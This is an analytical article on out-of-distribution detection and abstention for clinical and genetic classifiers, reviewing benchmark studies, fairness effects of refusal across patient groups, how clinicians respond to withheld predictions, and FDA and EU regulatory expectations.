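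Confidence-based scores reflect a classifier's uncertainty about which known class is correct, which is not evidence that an input comes from outside the training distribution. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is right and the classifier's uncertainty is high, although the photographs are in-distribution. Confidence-based scores separated these from photographs of unfamiliar categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, classifiers labelled unfamiliar pictures of striped textures about as confidently as familiar photographs. Across 14 networks, with cut-offs that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence-based scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

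Some developers instead measure how much several plausible versions of a model disagree. This disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so it shrinks as familiar data accumulate. In a test with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection of unfamiliar cases got worse as the training set grew. A hospital would have the same problem, because it would still see new kinds of patient after collecting more records of familiar kinds.

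### Outliers, an extra class and density models

Li and colleagues then examine the usual fixes. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their collections of unfamiliar categories, but not on handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the outliers used in training. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects, where the correct label hadn't changed. A dengue classifier trained to be undecided about foreign profiles might likewise make fewer correct predictions abroad.

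An "unseen" class worked only when the outliers used to train the network resembled those it was tested on later. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Density models are limited in a different way, because they estimate only p(x), how common a profile is in the training data. The chance that a profile comes from elsewhere depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and so also on what the foreign profiles look like. Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement, in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar values has an AUROC of about 0.86. A model wrongly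 centred far below 0 reaches 0.92, because it ranks every larger value as stranger and the unfamiliar values tend to be larger. Improving a density model can therefore make it a worse detector, even without a confounder like the GC content that made the likelihood unreliable on unknown bacteria.

### How far the criticism reaches

Li and colleagues conclude that the approach is "fundamentally flawed". Their argument shows that training on known classes guarantees nothing about unknown ones, but not that the learned features are useless. A network that must separate 91 tumour types is much more likely to need site 2 than one that separates only two types, and the researchers agree that training on many classes generally improves detection. But even with the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error was above 5% on the hardest collection, and practical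 scores did worse.

The best evidence on the other side comes from far OOD data. The St. Jude scores separated brain tumours from sarcomas with AUROCs above 0.95, and some detectors can tell one hospital database from another almost perfectly. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 21 detection methods on 56 image classifiers, also gives evidence against the idea that detectors only find inputs the classifier gets wrong. Some detectors could tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had mislabelled. Methods based on confidence did much worse at this, as expected from Li and colleagues' second premise.

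Some apparent failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a near OOD benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting the error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still presents its findings as supporting Li and colleagues, because a gap remained between ordinary detectors and those given examples of the unfamiliar data.

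For a genetic classifier, the criticism therefore matters most for near OOD profiles, such as a new subtype of a known brain tumour.

### Same profile, different risk

All these problems concern information that the profile contains and the score overlooks. In concept shift, the information isn't in the profile at all.

Suppose 100 patients in the training data share one genotype and 20 of them developed severe dengue. The classifier learns to give this genotype a 20% risk and labels it "mild". A few years later, a different type of the virus reaches the same city, many people are on their second infection, and 60 of the next 100 patients with that genotype become severely ill. The classifier is now wrong about 60 patients instead of 20. Their profile is still common in the training data, so a score that accepted the earlier patients accepts these too. Better features, more SNPs or a perfect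 density model would not change this.

Differences in care can have the same effect. If a hospital gives fluids earlier than is usual in Recife, some of its patients may have a mild course when they would have become severely ill in Recife. Two hospitals might also define "severe" differently, so the correct answer for the same patient could depend on the hospital.

A score may still catch some concept shift by luck, since the link between SNPs and disease often changes with ancestry. Recording whatever differs is more dependable. A blood test could show whether a patient has had dengue before, which a genotype can't, but the classifier could use the result only if its training data included enough patients with and without past infection. All the Recife patients had virus type 3, so a written rule could restrict the classifier to that type and decline a patient with type 2 without any learned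 score. To detect shift from causes that nobody has thought to record, a hospital has to compare predictions with its patients' later outcomes.

### Unfamiliar patients the classifier gets right

Refusing a suitable profile is easier to overlook than missing an unsuitable one, because withheld predictions are rarely checked. Suppose 100 patients come from a population absent from the training data, and the classifier would be right about 90 of them. Refusing them all prevents 10 errors but loses 90 correct answers. Under Chow's rule, this breaks even when an error is ten times as bad as a refusal. For example, restricting the 313-SNP breast cancer score to European women would exclude Latina women, even though the score ranked them nearly as well.

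*Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging a score by how accurate the classifier is on the inputs it accepts, rather than by how many foreign inputs it refuses. The paper defines a classifier's competence region as all inputs whose score is at most a cut-off α. A score is suitable if accuracy in this region falls steadily as α rises and stranger inputs are accepted.

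In one study, a classifier trained on photographs, paintings and sketches was tested on cartoons, which differ from its training images in nearly every way. Among the examples shown, it classified all nine cartoons with the lowest scores correctly, but only two of the nine with the highest. Refusing every cartoon would have thrown away many correct answers.

The full study covers 32 such tasks, nine classifiers and nine scores. The cut-off always accepted 95% of familiar images. The table gives median results for three of the six image collections, comparing distance to the nearest neighbours with the classifier's highest probability:

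| Collection | Nearest neighbours: accuracy gained | Images accepted | Highest probability: accuracy gained | Images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, new locations | 32 points | 37% | 4 points | 85% |
| Objects in a new artistic style | 11 points | 66% | 7 points | 84% |
| Car interiors, new vehicle | 4 points | 28% | 4 points | 60% |

Refusing 63% of the wild animal images looks justified. In a task with exactly these median values, accuracy would be about 51 points lower on the refused images than on the accepted ones. For the car interiors the difference would be less than 6 points, so the nearest-neighbour score would refuse 72% of the images even though the classifier would be nearly as accurate on them as on the rest. Using the highest probability as the score gave the same gain with far fewer refusals.

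Müller and colleagues also added images from categories the classifier had no label for, up to 25% of the total, to four of the collections, not including the car interiors. The nearest-neighbour score and another embedding-based score improved accuracy more than two scores based only on the classifier's output, and their advantage tended to grow with the share of such images. A hospital therefore has more reason to choose an embedding-based score if it expects diseases new to the classifier than if it expects only known diseases in unfamiliar patients.

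*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows even more clearly that models good at recognising unfamiliar images are not necessarily good at avoiding errors. The clinical task was to recognise which of four views a fetal ultrasound scan showed: abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. The researchers also trained networks on the same images to predict the scanner model, the image type or the mother's body mass index group. They trained 160 models in total, covering the four tasks and eight ways of measuring uncertainty, with five repetitions of each combination.

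For almost every method, uncertainty from the scanner networks best detected images from another site and from African clinics with less advanced equipment. But when the researchers used each network's uncertainty to decide when the view classifier should abstain, the scanner networks did worse than networks trained to recognise the views. A scan from an older machine can look very different and still clearly show a femur.

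The abstention test used only scans of the four known views, so it doesn't show which score would best protect against an unknown view. The lesson for known classes probably applies to tumours too. A score that responds to the version of a methylation array may detect a new array perfectly but refuse many tumours that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Wong and colleagues recommend judging a score by out-of-distribution detection if it is meant to warn that the data have changed, and by how well it performs at abstention if it decides which cases go to a clinician.

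### Evidence from genomics

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler, 2026) compares three ways of measuring a model's uncertainty. A deep ensemble trains ten networks separately. A Bayesian neural network learns a range of plausible values for each weight. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network each time it makes a prediction. All three use the standard deviation of the repeated predictions as the uncertainty score.

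One of their tasks was to predict which of three proteins binds to a short stretch of human RNA. The researchers then applied the trained models to eight coronavirus genomes, including two versions of SARS-CoV-2, cut into pieces of the same length. The AUROC for telling viral from human sequences was 0.89 for dropout, 0.87 for the Bayesian network and 0.84 for the ensemble. But at a cut-off that accepted 95% of human sequences, the three methods flagged only 41%, 35% and 26% of the viral ones, giving false acceptance rates of 59%, 65% and 74%.

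Nobody knows which of the three proteins binds to these viral sequences, so the test can't show whether the accepted predictions were wrong. Some may well have been right, since these human proteins could recognise the same short pattern in a virus.

Another experiment, on identifying types of bone marrow cell, did have correct labels to check against. The researchers left out five samples, one at a time, and tested the models on the missing sample. Accuracy was between 97.7% and 99.8%, about the same as when cells from every donor appeared in training, and uncertainty was no higher than usual. This suggests that a new donor needn't be a problem. However, the test was easier than it sounds, because the classifier received embeddings from a separate network designed to remove differences between donors and laboratories. The researchers appear to have computed these embeddings once, with the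 left-out samples included.

Saran and colleagues also used the Bayesian network's uncertainty to filter predictions for 27 proteins. The filter kept 65% of the sequences and raised mean average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks true binding sites, from 0.20 to 0.22. This seems a small improvement for losing about a third of the predictions. The filter kept 68% of the true sites of the five proteins with the most training data but 57% for the five with the least.

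### Older benchmarks on hospital records

Two earlier studies tested many detectors on tables of clinical measurements, which are closer in form to a SNP panel than photographs are. Both predate the newest methods and are mainly of historical interest. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) used two American databases of intensive care patients to train models that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. It left one group of patients out of training at a time, such as newborns, people admitted for planned treatment or people with epilepsy, and found that the models' uncertainty picked out only the newborns.

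Most of the models also failed on corrupted data. The researchers multiplied one measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. As the errors grew, these models' uncertainty scores got worse at detecting them, until they ranked corrupted records as more familiar than real ones. A classifier extrapolates in the same way when it becomes more confident about a patient with an extreme number of risk versions. Two simple density models avoided the problem.

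Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the exercise with newer methods and about 73,000 patients. Their far OOD test used one database for training and the other as foreign data. For near OOD, they split a single database by age, ethnicity or the unit that first treated the patient. The table gives AUROCs for an autoencoder, which scores a record by how badly it reconstructs it, and a normalising flow, a flexible density model:

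| Training group | Foreign group | Autoencoder | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU database | MIMIC-IV database | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| MIMIC-IV database | eICU database | 0.998 | 0.874 |
| White patients, eICU | Other ethnicities, eICU | 0.551 | 0.611 |
| Over 70, eICU | Younger, eICU | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| Cardiac unit, MIMIC-IV | Other units, MIMIC-IV | 0.794 | 0.318 |
| Over 70, MIMIC-IV | Younger, MIMIC-IV | 0.568 | 0.516 |

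The researchers conclude that far OOD detection is nearly solved for such data and near OOD detection is not. Both conclusions need some care. Hospitals may record the same measurement in different ways, so separating two databases could be as easy as separating two arrays, and as irrelevant to the prediction. An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't always mean that a detector failed. If younger and older patients have nearly the same measurements, no detector could separate them, and the mortality model might work equally well for both. Comparing the model's accuracy in the two groups would show whether it does.

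### Tests to run before a clinic uses the score

Developers should set the cut-off using in-distribution profiles and not change it afterwards. Where the true answers are known, they should report the classifier's accuracy on both refused and accepted profiles. If the two accuracies are about equal, refusing patients based on the score has no benefit.

The basic test for unknown diseases is to remove one class, retrain both the classifier and the score without it, and count how many of the removed cases the system accepts. Retraining is necessary because a network that has already learned the class will have kept the features that identify it. Results should be listed by class, since a good average can hide a tumour type that the system accepts nearly every time. Small classes limit what the test can prove. Even if the score refuses all 30 cases of a type, the actual rate of false acceptance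 could be as high as about 10%.

A near out-of-distribution (OOD) test withholds a class from the training data but keeps its closest relative, for example by leaving out one of several medulloblastoma subtypes. For a tumour classifier, the test should also include normal tissue missing from the reference set, such as newborn cerebellum. Sarcomas are too easy to recognise as unfamiliar to substitute for these samples.

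gGAN was never tested on a held-out population. Such a test requires patients with known outcomes from a population the training data don't cover. Developers have to remove that population from every stage, including the unlabelled profiles, the choice of SNPs and any pretrained embedding. Refusing most of these patients is a good result only if the classifier does badly on them. If the classifier accepts them and is often wrong, the cause could be concept shift, and adjusting the score probably won't help.

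Platform changes are simpler to study because a laboratory can measure the same samples on the old and new arrays. A sample's diagnosis can't have changed between arrays, so if the classifier still labels it correctly but the score now refuses it, the refusal is a mistake. If the classifier now labels it wrongly and the score still accepts it, that is a miss. Comparing different patients on the two arrays can't separate these effects from differences between the patients.

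Developers can test how missing markers affect the score by deleting values from complete profiles, filling the gaps as the clinic's software would, and scoring the profiles again. They should test both suitable and foreign profiles, because filling gaps can make a foreign profile look suitable. Suppose the score is the square root of the summed squared differences from the training average across 12 SNPs, and the system refuses profiles that score above 5. It would refuse a foreign profile that scores 6. But if six SNPs that contribute half the sum fail, and the software replaces them with training averages, the score drops to 4.2 and the system accepts the profile. Deleting markers at random isn't enough, because a failed reagent or a new array version tends to remove the same markers from every patient.

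## Who is refused and what happens next

A classifier that uses a compatibility score usually refuses patients at a higher rate if they come from groups that are scarce in the training data. Average profiles, nearest neighbours and fitted densities depend mostly on the largest group, so members of a small group can score as unusual even when they are typical of their own group. The cut-off adds to the imbalance if most of the calibration profiles also come from the largest group.

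### One cut-off for two groups

Suppose a hospital has 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B. Group B's scores average one standard deviation higher, and the hospital sets a single cut-off that accepts 95% of all patients:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 |
| Refused | 30 | 20 |
| Coverage | 96.7% | 80% |
| Errors if the system answers everyone | 45 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
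| Errors among accepted patients | 36 (4.1%) | 14 (17.5%) |

Group B makes up 10% of the patients but 40% of the refusals. The system refuses Group B patients six times as often as other patients, and its error rate for those it does classify is still more than four times as high. The overall error rate falls from 6.5% to 5.3%, but it does not show these differences between groups.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), which studies image classifiers, proves that groups have equal coverage at every cut-off only if the score is statistically independent of group. A score that detects unfamiliar ancestry depends on ancestry, so it can't meet this condition.

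Software that searches for crime or fraud has the same problem. *FairOD* (2020) reports that outlier detectors can flag people merely because they belong to a statistical minority, and it proposes evening out the flagging rates between groups. That makes sense for fraud, since belonging to a minority is no sign of guilt. The argument for equal rates is weaker in medicine, because a classifier trained on few members of a group may be less reliable for them.

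Patients with incomplete records may also get no useful answer. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) describes a system that lists the possible answers for each person: Parkinson's disease, an atypical form of it, or neither. For the people with the least complete records, one version listed all three answers 97% of the time, which doesn't help a doctor narrow the diagnosis. Another version did so only 64% of the time, but its lists left out the correct answer for 19% of the healthy people, against a target of 10%.

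### When refusal widens the gap

Refusal can also bring the largest gains in accuracy to groups the model already served well. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, with models that abstained when their confidence was low. In a language task, withholding half of all predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. In a hair-colour task, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more.

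Jones and colleagues explain this by giving each prediction a margin. Its size is the model's confidence, and it is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the system withholds every prediction with confidence below 1. If the average margin is 1, accuracy rises from 84% to 96%. If the average is −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, because most of the confident predictions are wrong. The researchers prove that, for a broad family of symmetrical curves, refusal raises a group's accuracy if the model is right about more than half its members and lowers it if the model is right about fewer.

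One of the tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet. Letting the model abstain sometimes raised accuracy for these patients and sometimes lowered it. A genetic classifier could fail in the same way if it relied on a SNP that accompanies a harmful variant in only one population.

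A recent study of intensive care patients partly confirms the pattern. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained models to predict 25 conditions from hospital records and chest X-rays. The main model's AUROC was 0.739 with no refusals, but it averaged 0.705 over a range of abstention cut-offs. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, particularly on rare conditions. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the 0.705 average to 0.764, although they say the gains for individual conditions were rarely significant.

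The explanation may be simpler. If a condition is rare, a patient with a predicted risk of 40% is among both the most uncertain cases and the most likely to be ill, so refusing uncertain cases removes many patients who have the condition. The researchers' measure of overconfidence has a related weakness. They calculate it separately for patients who have the condition, and even a well-calibrated model gives many of these patients a low probability if the condition is hard to predict. Under either explanation, the refusal rule works badly for people with rare conditions.

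Groups defined by clinical risk may be more important to check than those defined by ancestry, age or sex. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audits Alzheimer's forecasts that give a range meant to contain the true value a set share of the time. The ranges met their target overall but fell short for the high-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 tests. With a 90% target, they contained the true value for only 83% of people with more severe symptoms. The shortfalls were concentrated in clinical-risk groups rather than demographic ones.

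### What the remedies cost

The hospital could set a separate cut-off for each group so that it accepts 95% of each. It would then refuse 45 patients from group A and 5 from group B. If 12 of those 45 predictions and 2 of those 5 would have been wrong, the error rate among accepted patients becomes 3.9% in group A and 18.9% in group B. More people in group B get an answer, but a larger share of those answers are wrong. To make the error rates equal instead, the hospital would have to refuse far more of group B.

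Separate cut-offs also require enough calibration profiles from each group, and the laboratory has to assign every patient to a group, which is difficult for people of mixed ancestry.

A more elaborate system can choose between several models. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a system for skin images that sends each case either to a model specialised in one patient group or to a clinician. When it sent about half the cases to clinicians, 35% of all cases went to the model for the patient's own group and 15% to the model for the other group. Sending a case to the wrong model did limited harm because each model also performed adequately on the other group. The main drawback is that clinicians still have to handle half the cases.

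Recruiting more patients from group B is slower and more expensive, but it can improve the predictions if the new patients' outcomes are known. Adding people from group B whose outcomes are unknown, much as gGAN's developers added the 1000 Genomes profiles, could reduce refusals while leaving the error rate at 20%.

Developers can also make better use of the patient data they already have. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss. Abstention then improved accuracy for that group in all five datasets. The method requires group labels during training, which many datasets lack.

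Reporting coverage and errors by group is the easiest step, and every developer should take it, but it doesn't improve anyone's prediction. The figures for small groups are also imprecise. With 14 errors among 80 accepted patients, the 95% confidence interval for group B's error rate runs from about 10% to 28%.

Checking fairness only across broad groups can miss disparities that affect smaller ones. In medical imaging, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to search for subgroups and found larger performance gaps between them than between the usual demographic groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) states that models that abstain based on confidence disproportionately decline members of small subgroups, while researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups.

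### Protection or denial of service

Refusing some groups more often than others can be a sign that a safeguard works. *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a model that flagged its predictions as highly uncertain for 36% of patients at rural and primary-care sites, compared with 13% at specialist centres, and calls this "equity-aware behaviour". On this view, when a model has little information about a patient, a warning is better for the patient than a confident guess. If a polygenic score wrongly places a woman at low risk of breast cancer, she might skip screening she needs.

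Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that abstention disadvantages the people a model declines, because they wait longer and depend on the unaided judgement of whoever handles their case, while others get a decision informed by the model. Their examples come from credit and criminal justice in the UK, not medicine. They conclude that withholding uncertain predictions risks unlawful discrimination if the refusals fall mostly on protected groups. They would rather show the prediction with a warning. This keeps the information available but also carries legal risk, and they acknowledge that it may not lead to better decisions.

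I think the answer depends mostly on what the refused patients get instead.

In the two-group example, 14 of the 20 predictions that the classifier withheld from group B would have been right. Refusal helps the group if a specialist then diagnoses 18 of those 20 patients correctly, but harms it if the only alternative is a rushed judgement that is right for 10. The same cut-off can therefore help patients at a well-equipped hospital and harm them at a clinic with no specialist.

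An institution could also misuse abstention to deny service to people it doesn't want to serve, and researchers have proposed audits to detect this.

### How clinicians respond

Developers often assume that clinicians handle refused cases as well as they would have without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a pre-registered experiment with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which could occur in any combination.

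Everyone judged three cases without AI. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions and 134 to use a version that withheld some. Because the researchers knew the diagnoses, they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of the total withheld, to imitate an imperfect system. In place of each withheld prediction, the clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you". The results cover only the decisions for which the system would withhold its prediction:

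| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They also rated these cases as slightly harder.

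The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, while the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. Every clinician judged the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

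A brain tumour report is similarly partial when it gives the tumour family but withholds the subclass. Many other genetic tests have only one prediction to withhold, and clinicians may respond differently when it is withheld. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier conservation experiment with a single prediction, in which deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

### What should follow a refusal

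A report should state plainly that a missing prediction is not a negative result. It should also give the reason for the refusal, because different reasons call for different next steps. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which concerns language models in medicine, distinguishes asking for more information about the patient from passing the case to a clinician.

More information helps when a profile is incomplete, contaminated or ambiguous. The laboratory can repeat a failed measurement, request a sample with more tumour cells, or run a test that separates the two most likely diagnoses. If the profile is unfamiliar, repeating the same test will probably give the same result, so a specialist should review the case using other evidence. For a brain tumour, this evidence could include the tissue's appearance under a microscope and DNA sequencing. A dengue patient whose profile is declined should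 get the same monitoring they would have received without the classifier.

For an unfamiliar profile, the report might read: "The test made no prediction because this profile is unlike those used to develop it. The sample passed quality checks. This result does not indicate low risk. We recommend specialist review." The laboratory should also record the eventual diagnosis, because patients like these are often missing from the training data.

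*Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* proposes physician review or confirmatory genetic testing for cases where its classifier withholds a prediction. Keeping only the 70% most confident predictions raised accuracy from 93% to at least 95%. If the new figure was exactly 95%, about nine in ten of the withheld predictions were correct, so most of the staff time and money spent on follow-up would go to patients whose predictions were already right.

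### What regulators ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with unsuitable inputs partly through the information it requests before a device goes on sale. Its draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on 7 January 2025, recommends that developers describe the device's inputs, compatible measuring equipment, intended users and clinical setting. It also recommends that they collect representative data, test performance across subgroups and watch for changes in the inputs after release. If users can adjust a setting such as an alert threshold, the draft recommends explaining how this could affect decisions.

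FDA's draft recommendations are non-binding and would remain so in a final version, which is on the "B-list" of the agency's planned guidance documents. FDA's quality rules are binding and require manufacturers to validate a device for its intended use. FDA set 2 February 2026 as the effective date for a revised version of those rules.

Many genetic classifiers probably don't qualify for the exemption from device rules that covers some decision-support software. According to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a summary of guidance FDA issued on 6 January 2026, the exemption excludes software that analyses signals from in vitro diagnostic tests, which are done on samples such as blood or tissue.

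The EU's AI Act requires the data used to develop high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative of the people they are meant for. As of October 2026, the Act's requirements for high-risk medical devices do not yet apply.
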